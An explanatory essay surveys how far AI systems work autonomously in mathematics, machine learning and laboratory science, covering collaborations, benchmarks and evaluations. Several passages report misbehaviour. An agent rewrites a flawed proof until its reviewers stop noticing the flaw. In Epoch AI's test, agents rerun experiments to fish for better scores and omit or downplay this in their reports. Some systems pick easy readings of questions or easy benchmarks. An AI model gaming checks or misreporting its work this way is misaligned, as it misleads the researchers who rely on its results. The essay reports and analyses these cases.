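Feng and colleagues grade two papers as real collaborations, which they call LeeSeo26 and BKKKZ26 after the authors' initials or surnames.

LeeSeo26 is about networks of points, some of which are joined by lines. An independent set is a selection of points with no line between any two of them. Three points joined in a row have five independent sets: the empty selection, each point alone, and the two ends together. Physicists use independent sets to model gas molecules that repel each other and so can't occupy neighbouring positions.

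Large networks have too many independent sets to list, so mathematicians look for a lower bound, a number the total can't fall below. Sah, Sawhney, Stoner and Zhao found one in 2019. Each point with d neighbours gets the value (d + 2)^(1/(d + 1)), and the product of these values is the lower bound. For three points in a row, it is 3^(1/2) × 4^(1/3) × 3^(1/2), or about 4.76, just below the true total of five.

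Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo wanted to generalise this result. They first used Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model meant for difficult reasoning, to prove an inequality they needed. Several other AI systems could prove it too. Lee and Seo then asked Aletheia about a harder case with two types of molecule, in which molecules of different types don't repel each other. It returned a proof outline with several of the main intermediate results and the idea of using certain "dual sets". Lee and Seo worked out the details, and in some places they kept only Aletheia's statements and found simpler proofs of their own.

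People usually devise the strategy and give a machine the smaller technical questions, so this nearly reversed the roles. Lee and Seo gave the same question to other models, but only Aletheia's answer was useful. Nobody can know whether they would have found the strategy themselves, but it wasn't easy to get elsewhere. The second condition is more doubtful, because Lee and Seo changed what they did after seeing Aletheia's outline but completed the proof without consulting Aletheia again.

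BKKKZ26 describes more exchange between mathematicians and AI. Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham had asked whether a sum of the form 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + … must be irrational (not equal to any fraction of two whole numbers) when the a's are whole numbers that grow very quickly. Aletheia solved this without help. Five mathematicians then extended the result from products of two neighbouring terms to products of any fixed number of them, and asked Gemini Deep Think for an interesting further generalisation.

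The AI suggested raising each term in a product to its own power, and gave informal reasons why the result should still hold. The mathematicians turned this into a rigorous proof and weakened one of the assumptions. The original version required a certain measure of growth to tend to infinity, but they showed that it need only keep reaching new heights, even if it falls back in between. They also found examples showing that they could not weaken the assumptions further. Each side built on what the other had just done, so both conditions seem to hold, although "the system" here was two Google systems.

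Lee and one of the five, Sang-hyun Kim, also co-wrote the paper that grades these collaborations. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such successes were unusual. LeeSeo26 grew out of a broader test on research problems, and the AI made no progress by itself on most of them.

### A workspace for mathematicians

In both papers, people had to carry ideas between separate conversations and systems. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind workspace from May 2026 that keeps a whole project in one place. A mathematician talks to a coordinating agent, which asks them to clarify the question and writes down the goals for their approval. It then starts several lines of work in parallel, such as a literature review, a computer search and an attempted proof, each with its own agents.

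The mathematician can step in while the agents are working. Each line of work produces a paper with margin notes that give the sources of claims. Reviewer agents must approve the paper before the workspace marks it as finished. If they refuse, the mathematician sees a warning, and the coordinating agent may ask for help. The workspace also keeps a record of failed attempts so that people and agents don't unknowingly repeat them.

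Marc Lackenby used it on a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of open questions about groups. Mathematicians often describe a group by listing basic moves and rules about them. For example, one move x, with the rule that doing x twice changes nothing, describes a half-turn. Without the rule, repeating x never returns to the start, so the group is infinite. A description of a finite group is "just finite" if removing any one of its rules makes the group infinite. A description with a redundant rule, such as that doing x four times changes nothing, is not just finite, because the group stays finite when that rule is removed. The problem is whether every finite group has at least one just finite description.

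The system started two lines of work, one to prove that the answer is yes and one to prove that it is no. One agent found ways to construct descriptions that aren't just finite, but recognised that this didn't settle the question, since the same group could have other descriptions. A reviewer agent then noticed a method that might prove the answer is yes. The first agent switched to that method and wrote up an argument, but a reviewer found a gap in it.

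Lackenby read the rejected proof and saw in it a "really, really clever proof strategy". When he read the reviewer's criticism, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. He explained how, and the system wrote a complete proof that the answer to the question is yes. Lackenby then generalised the result, added examples and sent the paper back for another review, which found two minor errors.

This case meets both conditions more clearly than any of the earlier ones. The system supplied the strategy, Lackenby supplied the missing step, and each responded to the other's work several times. Lackenby had advised Google DeepMind on the design of the workspace, so he knew it better than most users would. But Zheng and colleagues say none of their researchers supervised his work on the problem or intervened in it.

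Two other users had simpler exchanges. Gergely Bérczi supplied a detailed note on some conjectures, including what he had learned from earlier failures with another AI system. The workspace produced proofs of two of them, which mathematicians were still checking when Zheng and colleagues wrote. It also found that one conjecture was false in the two smallest cases, and changed the statement accordingly. Semon Rezchikov got a proof of a result he needed, and quickly learned that a different approach didn't work. He said that without the system, "I could have easily spent a week dreaming about what was there".

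Some other users found the workspace less helpful. In one failure, an agent can't repair a flawed argument and keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. In another, the agents never agree, and their reasoning gets worse with each round. The first is more dangerous because it looks like success, and a mathematician who trusts the reviewers' approval may check such a proof less carefully than a proof with an obvious gap.

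### Does the pair beat either partner alone?

A person and an AI system can work together well and still do worse than one of them would alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish augmentation, in which the pair does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone.

Two of the experiments they discuss show the difference:

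| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | Synergy |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |

When people can overrule an AI, the pair does better than the AI alone only if the people correct more mistakes than they introduce. For every 100 hotel reviews, the pair got four fewer right than the AI alone, so people must have introduced four more mistakes than they corrected.

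Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 measurements from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Augmentation was common, with human-AI pairs doing better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But there was no synergy on average, because the pairs did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23 standard deviations.

The result depended on the task and on which partner was stronger. Pairs performed worse than the stronger partner alone when they had to choose between given options. They did better at creating things, such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the measurements came from such tasks, and the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

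Those AI systems were far weaker than current ones, and many of the tasks were simple decisions. Someone deciding whether a review is fake has to choose between two finished answers, but research partners can use part of an answer. Lackenby, for example, could take the strategy from a failed proof and leave the rest. So the average may understate the room for synergy in research.

In one direct comparison by Gottweis and colleagues, seven biomedical experts wrote their best guesses for 15 difficult research goals, and Co-Scientist tried to improve them. The improved versions eventually had higher Elo ratings than both the original guesses and the hypotheses Co-Scientist had developed alone. Synergy would produce this pattern, but the ratings came from Co-Scientist's own system, and nobody tested whether the improved ideas were true. The experts also had no further role after writing their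 guesses. Gottweis and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

The AI co-mathematician's test scores don't settle the question either. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, a record at the time. The model it is built on had solved 19%. But the developers turned off conversation with the user for this test, so the score measures what the agents can do without a mathematician. A test of synergy would also need some mathematicians to work on similar problems alone and others to work on them with the system, all under the same time limit.

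Lackenby's proof is a better example of synergy, though it is only one case. The system had stopped at a proof that its own reviewer rejected, and Lackenby found the strategy in that proof, so neither solved the problem alone. With more time or a newer model, the system might have filled the gap itself.

Lackenby thinks the system works best when the user knows the area well. This fits the finding that human-AI pairs do better when the person is the stronger partner, at least if the person is stronger at the part of the task that matters. Here that part was seeing how to repair the proof. If future systems become better than specialists at that too, people may still get much better results with a system than without one, but the system may do just as well without them.

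## What would make a collaborator autonomous?

Even if the AI co-mathematician had repaired its own proof, it would still have needed Lackenby to bring it the problem. An autonomous collaborator has to do three things on its own: solve a given problem, take a project from an open question to a finished account of the answer, and choose problems worth solving. In mathematics, the best systems of December 2026 can often do the first. The evidence for the other two is much weaker.

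### Solving a given problem

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which supplied the strategy for LeeSeo26, consists of three agents. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws in it, and a reviser corrects them. This repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. All three use the same underlying model, so it isn't obvious why the verifier should notice what the generator missed. Feng and colleagues found that a model recognises more of its mistakes when it examines the finished solution separately from the reasoning that produced it. One possible explanation they give is that a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

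Aletheia's most substantial autonomous result is about eigenweights, which are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Three mathematicians had worked out some of them but didn't know how to find them all. Aletheia received three requests in turn, each for the eigenweights of a different family of groups, and answered all three correctly. It used methods from algebraic combinatorics, a field the mathematicians didn't know well. Gemini Deep Think, which used the same base model without Aletheia's cycle of checking and revising, failed on all three.

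People posed the questions and wrote the paper, but Aletheia produced all the mathematics in it. One success is weak evidence of how often such a system succeeds, because failures rarely become public. To find out, the group gave Aletheia all 700 problems that a database of Erdős's questions listed as open in December 2025. It returned 212 answers that its verifier rated potentially correct. Mathematicians judged 200 of them right or wrong and found the other 12 ambiguous.

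| Kind of answer | Number | Share of the 200 marked answers | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Correct, and answers the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| New, as far as anyone can tell | 4 | 2.0% | 0.6% |

The success rate therefore ranges from 0.6% to 31.5%, depending on what counts as a success and on the denominator. A mathematician deciding whether to read one of Aletheia's answers needs the rates out of 200 answers, while somebody wondering how many open problems it can solve needs the rates out of 700 problems. An announcement of "four open Erdős problems" would be accurate but would not give a rate.

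Fifty of the 63 correct answers misinterpreted the problem and validly answered a different, often trivial, question from the one Erdős meant to ask. When a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer. A proof assistant would not necessarily catch this, because it checks whether a proof establishes a statement, not whether the statement is the intended one.

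Of the 13 remaining answers, five pointed to a published solution, four independently rediscovered one, and four were new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, counts five new answers and eight already in the literature, but Feng and colleagues' latest tables list problem 935 among the rediscoveries, which leaves four new answers. Two of the four solve only part of a problem, and the group's experts thought none of them would make a research paper alone.

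Many of these problems had probably stayed open because few people had looked at them. The answer to problem 1089 was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently didn't realise they had solved an Erdős problem. Aletheia may also have reproduced some solutions from its training data without identifying their source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They also call their count of new results an upper bound, because they may have missed earlier solutions in the literature.

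A newer version of Aletheia did better on FirstProof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published solutions to. Feng and colleagues ran it twice, and both runs answered the same six problems and not the other four. According to most of the experts consulted, one run got four right, the other got five, and together they solved all six, although two of seven experts disagreed about one solution. The problems were mostly intermediate steps from larger projects, so they were less significant than open questions but a fair sample of what mathematicians work on. It was also useful that Aletheia left problems unanswered when it had no solution, since checking a wrong proof can take days.

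### From minor results to major ones

Early in 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to a major advance. That changed in May, when OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

The conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If the points form a square grid with unit spacing, each interior point has four partners, one in each direction. On a finer grid, where one unit equals five grid steps, a point far enough from the edges has 12: four that are five steps away along a grid line, and eight that are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². With larger grids and carefully chosen spacing, the number of partners keeps growing, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, but OpenAI's model found one that does.

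OpenAI announced the result on 20 May, in a post that *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists among its references. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) notes that people have also checked a shorter version. The model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for geometry. Resolving a central conjecture that specialists had failed to settle for 80 years is a major advance.

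*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all produced by its then-unreleased model Astra and with proofs checked in Lean. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for minimum spanning trees.

Suppose a company wants to connect 1,000 towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every town. A simple way to find it is to go through the links from cheapest to most expensive, adding each one unless it completes a loop. But this requires sorting the links by cost, so doubling the number of links more than doubles the running time. Computer scientists wanted a linear-time algorithm, whose running time grows in proportion to the number of links.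 They found one in the 1990s that relies on random choices, but finding a deterministic one, which makes no random choices, remained an open problem for decades.

The paper by Khanna, Putterman and Song gives a deterministic one. In the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes them as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified its output.

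"Minimal" human input could still include a useful hint. For the eigenweights, Feng and colleagues published every prompt, so anyone can see that the mathematicians only posed questions. With a similar record, readers could check whether the spanning tree result was equally independent. Even with a hint, the result as the three researchers describe it would be much closer to autonomous work than to assistance.

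### Running a whole project

Unlike mathematical problems, most research projects don't come with a definition of success, so whoever runs one has to decide what to test, when an approach has failed, and when the evidence is good enough to publish.

The AI Scientist, developed by the company Sakana AI with several universities, attempts all of this in machine learning. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe four phases:

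1. A person names a subfield. The system builds up a list of ideas, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for testing it, then searches the literature and discards ideas that too closely resemble existing work.
2. It writes code, runs experiments and keeps notes on the results. It can start from code that people provide or write its own. In the second case it tries many versions of the program, and carries the best one forward through four stages: a first investigation, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and tests that remove parts of the method to see which ones matter.
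3. It fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots, and searches for papers to cite over 20 rounds.
4. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

The Automated Reviewer agrees with real conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. Its balanced accuracy on papers from 2025 was 66%, the same as the human figure. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The average hides a large difference in the kinds of mistake:

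| Reviewer | Rejects a paper that was good enough for the conference | Accepts a paper that wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 52% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 17% | 52% |

Lu and colleagues use the Automated Reviewer's scores to show that the papers improve with newer language models. The trend may well be real, but a reviewer that accepts half of all rejected papers can't establish that a particular paper is good.

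They also submitted three papers to human reviewers, with the organisers' permission, at a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the three, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned for any paper that succeeded. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

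The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. If three papers each have a 70% chance, the probability that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. One acceptance out of three is therefore not evidence of exceptional work, though the accepted paper ranked in the top 45% of submissions. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

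How much people were involved is more controversial. They supplied the workshop's theme and filtered the system's outputs at each stage, selecting papers that fitted the theme, were correctly formatted, and had code that ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Yet the University of British Columbia's announcement, *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), describes research from beginning to end "all without the assistance of humans".

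Lu and colleagues reply that nobody altered the papers. Without the filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers plus others, at a higher total cost. This is a good answer to the suspicion that people secretly wrote the research. It doesn't show that the system could have run the project without supervision, because running a project includes recognizing which results are unsound and discarding them.

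*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an independent test of the first version, suggests why the filtering was useful. Five of the system's 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and it labelled known ideas as novel. Lu and colleagues acknowledge similar problems in the later version, including underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations, but expect better models to fix many of them. Some faults are harder to spot in a finished paper. In the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh reports signs from tests of such systems that they choose inappropriate benchmarks, for example by preferring datasets on which it is easier to score highly.

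### Two unpublished questions

Peer review is a noisy way to measure any of this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second round would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances, although Lu and colleagues submitted theirs to only one workshop.

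Kirgis and colleagues propose "shadow evaluations". They take the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the people who wrote the paper to review the agent's attempt. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about the "personas", or characters, that language models can adopt, and how to control them. The second required a detector that warns when a kind of model that makes predictions from tables receives new data too different from the data it already has. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing for experiments.

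| | Personas | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| How it explored | Planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after 5 | Tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours |
| Share of the $3,000 used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References, against the original paper's | 16 against 52 | 36 against 69 |

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help. The group intervened three times, to patch a bug in the agents' software, to extend the deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for clearer writing. Most colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

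The agents lacked judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. After its early detectors failed, the second agent argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Human researchers with most of their time and money left would probably have started again.

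The agents also received reviews from other AI systems, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never reconsidered the whole approach. Making better use of these reviews might not solve the problem. Both papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

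Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The agents had to write a paper and had no way to abstain, which could have encouraged the second agent's sweeping negative claim. The exact scores should therefore be treated with caution, but these limitations can't explain why the agents stopped with more than half their money unspent.

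The group repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset than the first agent had, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI used a task with a clearer measure of success, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Agents had to invent a method of post-training, the further training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. Researchers had recently published one such method, SDPO, in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, a strong existing method to improve on,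 and no access to the internet.

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But it made training slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after equal time and counted only the changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have achieved this improvement by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported inflated results. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Since scores vary by chance, this makes even a useless method look good. With a standard deviation of one point, for example, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's final report didn't mention its reruns.

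Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may come from the tasks. Epoch AI's agents were trying to beat a score, while those in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy reviewers and were told to double-check their subagents' work. This is a guess, since each experiment was run only a few times.

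Newer models that already knew about SDPO still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to build it, then abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Having the idea is therefore only part of the difficulty. An agent can have the engineering skill to run an experiment and still be unable to make a promising method work as well as it should.

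A test from December 2026 includes some of these models' successors. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) gave 13 models 45 tasks from AI research. Each task has a working baseline and a best possible score, and a model's result is the share of the gap between them that it closes. For instance, if the baseline solves 11% of problems and the model's version solves 74%, the model has closed 63 of the 89 remaining percentage points, or 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average, 29.7%. On tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

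A perfect score may be impossible on some of these tasks, so 29.7% doesn't mean Astra is 29.7% as good as a human researcher. The tasks also come with a baseline and a scoring method, which makes them easier to organise than an open-ended project. The results still suggest that the newest models haven't overcome the weaknesses Epoch AI found.

### Who picked the problem?

Nearly all the successes have answered questions that people had already asked:

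| Result | Where the question came from | What the system could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights | Mathematicians working on the formula | The method |
| Four Erdős answers | Erdős, through a database | The method |
| Unit distance | Erdős, in 1946 | The method |
| Minimum spanning trees | Computer scientists, decades ago | The method |
| The AI Scientist's workshop paper | The system, within a theme set by people | The specific question and the method |
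| R(B₈, B₁₀) = 37 | Already an open problem | Which open problem to try, and the method |

The last result comes from AutoMath, a program that searches for open problems, keeps a queue of candidates, chooses some to attempt, and sends successful attempts for checking. The problem it solved is from Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics. Every pair of points in a set is joined by a red or blue line, and a "book" is a group of triangles that all share one side. With 37 points, there is always a red book of eight triangles or a blue book of ten, but 36 points can be joined without creating either.

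*An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* stresses that nobody has to "feed" AutoMath its problems. AutoMath really does choose them, but from questions that people have already thought worth writing down. As the Erdős run showed, a list of open problems mixes important questions with forgotten ones, and a program that looks for problems it can solve may favour the forgotten ones.

Another kind of choice comes up within a project, when a mathematician can't prove a theorem directly and has to find a smaller question that would help. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) presents a system that chooses such questions and revises them when it finds a counterexample. The system proved a conjecture about random triangulations that Le Gall made in 2014, and its records show how the final theorem depended on results from revised questions. On this problem and one other, the same software didn't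 reach the goal without the procedure for choosing questions. But the two sets of runs were done under different conditions, so the procedure may not fully explain the difference.

Choosing useful steps toward someone else's theorem is closer to what a scientist does than taking a problem from a list. But the theorem determines which steps are useful, whereas a scientist choosing a new research topic may have no larger goal to judge it by.

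### Measuring what is worth asking

Krenn and Champion argue that building an autonomous scientist requires defining curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty in terms that apply to machines as well as people. They want definitions that a computer can use to score questions, so that a system can look for those that score highly.

AI researchers have already given agents a simple version of curiosity. In a video game such as Super Mario, a player may need hundreds of moves to finish a level, so an agent that gets a reward only at the end has little to learn from. Researchers therefore also reward the agent for taking actions whose consequences it can't yet predict. It seeks out such actions, learns to predict their consequences, and moves on to others. Agents trained this way can learn to play many games without using the score.

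Unpredictability alone would be a poor guide to science, though. Nobody can predict the pattern of static on an untuned television, but a scientist who watched it all day would learn nothing. Two measures of surprise distinguish unpredictability from learning. Shannon surprisal measures how unlikely a result was, and equals −log₂ P bits for a result with probability P. Bayesian surprise measures how much the result changes one's beliefs. It is the sum, over all hypotheses, of each hypothesis's new probability times log₂(new probability / old probability).

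Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 50% chance that gene X encodes a certain enzyme. An experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result if gene X encodes the enzyme and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The result is positive, so the probability rises to 90%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

| Observation | Shannon surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
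|---|---|---|
| The exact sequence of 20 tosses of a coin known to be fair | 20 bits | 0 bits |
| The positive result about gene X | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

The coin sequence had less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, but seeing it doesn't change what we believe about the coin. A system that looked for Bayesian surprise would ignore the coin and test the gene.

This is an improvement, but it leaves two gaps. Bayesian surprise measures only changes in belief about hypotheses the system already represents. No result could have shifted Adam's belief toward the rival explanation for its glutaminase finding, for example, because Adam didn't represent that explanation. Bayesian surprise also doesn't measure importance. Counting the pebbles on a beach would greatly change most people's beliefs about how many there are, but it wouldn't be worth a scientist's time.

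Novelty is no easier to define. One measure is how many bits a computer needs to describe a new finding using its existing model of the field. Others are the finding's distance from known ones in a neural network's internal map, or the absence of a link between two concepts in a network built from published papers. Swanson's connection between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome would have scored well on the last measure, but so would any pair of topics that nobody has connected because they are unrelated.

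Psychologists often say that something is interesting if it is new or complex but still possible to understand. The second condition explains why a page of random symbols is boring. It also creates a problem for an autonomous scientist, since people may not be able to understand what a machine can.

Chef Watson, a 2013 IBM project, created recipes by maximising a combination of novelty and usefulness. It estimated novelty by how much a new dish would change the distribution of known recipes, a form of Bayesian surprise. It estimated usefulness from data on how pleasant people find different flavours. Professional chefs judged many of its recipes both novel and pleasant.

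Krenn and Champion regard this as evidence that a computer can approximate something as complex as creativity. The result is encouraging, but a dish is easier to judge than a scientific question. People can taste a dish and rate it within minutes, so IBM could draw on a large collection of ratings. Scientists may need decades to find out whether a question was a good one.

Krenn's group tried to collect something similar for science with SciMuse, which generates research ideas using a language model and a network of scientific concepts. More than 100 research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting the ideas were. Krenn's group now has over 4,000 rated ideas, but Krenn and Champion write that they "cannot yet explain what makes an idea or discovery interesting".

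With enough ratings, a system could learn to predict which ideas scientists will like without being given an explanation, much as a language model learns grammar without anyone writing down the rules. But it would also learn scientists' blind spots, and an idea that appeals to a group leader on first reading may turn out to be false or trivial. A more informative study would mix questions chosen by a system with questions chosen by specialists, hide which were which, and pursue a random selection of both for long enough to compare the results.

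In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of The AI Scientist's developers, imagines a different approach, in which communities of AI agents build on their own discoveries, as human scientists do, with no fixed end point. New questions would come from earlier answers. The agents would still need a way to tell promising directions from dead ends, the task on which the agents in the shadow evaluations did worst.

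Even if machines learn to choose good questions, Krenn and Champion expect people to keep setting the "grand directions" and deciding how to divide resources, because these decisions depend on ethics and societies' needs. A system could help identify the most informative malaria experiment, but people would still decide how much to spend on malaria rather than particle physics.

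## Why is experimental science behind mathematics?

Most of the autonomous results of 2026 are in mathematics and computer science. A proof assistant can check a formal proof in minutes or hours, so a system can find a mistake, fix it and try again many times a day. A system that proposes a drug or a material has to wait for an experiment, which takes longer, costs more and may give an unclear result.

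In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) gave an agent access to about 15 million calculations on crystals and asked it for a cheap, non-toxic semiconductor that nobody had yet tried in a solar cell. In 4 minutes and 20 seconds, the agent searched the database, rejected its first choice, chose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus, and planned how to make it. At that rate it could write more than 4,600 other plans in two weeks, but testing each one requires a laboratory and often takes weeks.

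| Claim | What checks it | Typical time | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof is valid | Proof assistant | Minutes or hours | Which step doesn't follow |
| A compound is stable | Quantum-mechanical calculation | Hours or days | That the compound is probably unstable |
| A laboratory can make the compound | Synthesis and measurement | Often weeks | That this recipe didn't work |
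| A drug helps patients | Clinical trials | Years | That it didn't help these patients at this dose |

Calculations can shorten the list of compounds to try, but they can't replace experiments. Pires and colleagues note that typical errors in the computed energies are about as large as the margins by which most compounds are stable.

### What a failed experiment shows

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with many other assumptions, such as that the instrument works and the sample is pure. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but scientists can't tell which by logic alone. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument to knowledge in general, and philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine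 problem.

A failed proof doesn't refute a theorem either. But a proof assistant identifies the step that fails, while a failed experiment may give no clue about what went wrong.

Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 50% chance that gene X encodes a certain enzyme. The test gives a positive result only if the hypothesis is right and the procedure works, and the procedure fails 30% of the time. After a negative result, the probability that the hypothesis is right falls to (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5), or 23%. The biologist would still be wrong to discard the hypothesis.

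A positive control would help. This is a second sample that should give a positive result whenever the procedure works. If the control is positive and gene X is negative, the hypothesis is false. If both are negative, the procedure failed and the probability is still 50%.

King wants AI systems to do this kind of detective work themselves, by proposing further experiments that distinguish a wrong hypothesis from a bad reagent, a faulty instrument or a mistaken analysis. This requires evidence of what physically happened. A robot told to dispense 100 microlitres may dispense less because of a blockage, but its command log will still record 100. A balance or a camera would provide better evidence.

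Successful experiments can also mislead. Adam's tests with all 11 chemicals supported its conclusion about the glutaminase gene, which was probably mistaken. King warns that a robot can "repeat a systematic error with exceptional precision", so a different kind of measurement is often more useful than repeating the same one.

### One turn of the cycle

A self-driving laboratory works in a cycle. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders, and its cycle goes roughly as follows:

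1. The software assembles what it knows: the computed energies of compounds, recipes from published papers, and its own earlier results.
2. It chooses a recipe for the target compound, including the starting powders and the temperature.
3. It turns the recipe into instructions for particular machines.
4. Robots mix the powders and heat them in a furnace.
5. An instrument fires X-rays at the product. A crystal scatters them in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and the software compares this with the patterns it would expect from possible products.
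6. The software updates its knowledge. If the target hasn't formed, it chooses another recipe and the cycle repeats.

Many self-driving laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the result of each possible experiment and how uncertain that prediction is, and a formula combines the two into a score. One simple formula adds them together. If recipe A should yield 70%, give or take 2 points, and recipe B 60%, give or take 15, their scores are 72 and 75. The laboratory tries recipe B because its yield is more likely to be much higher than predicted.

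This is a good way to find the best recipe but, like Eve's search for drugs, it needn't explain why that recipe works.

### Did A-Lab make anything new?

In 2023, A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Chemistry World reports that the lab did 21 experiments a day for 17 days. Other researchers soon re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

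Much of the dispute is about disorder. A calculation may predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regularly repeating positions. In the furnace, their atoms may instead scatter at random over the same positions. The result is a different material, often one chemists already know. The two materials can have very similar X-ray patterns, because the ordered crystal's pattern may have only a few faint extra lines.

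High temperatures favour this kind of mixing. The agent that Pires and colleagues tested rejected its first choice, SrSnS₂, because making it from simpler compounds would release only 6 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. Strontium and tin make up half of its atoms, so mixing them at random at a temperature T lowers the free energy by about ½kT ln 2 per atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 kelvin that is 30 meV, so the mixed version would probably be more stable.

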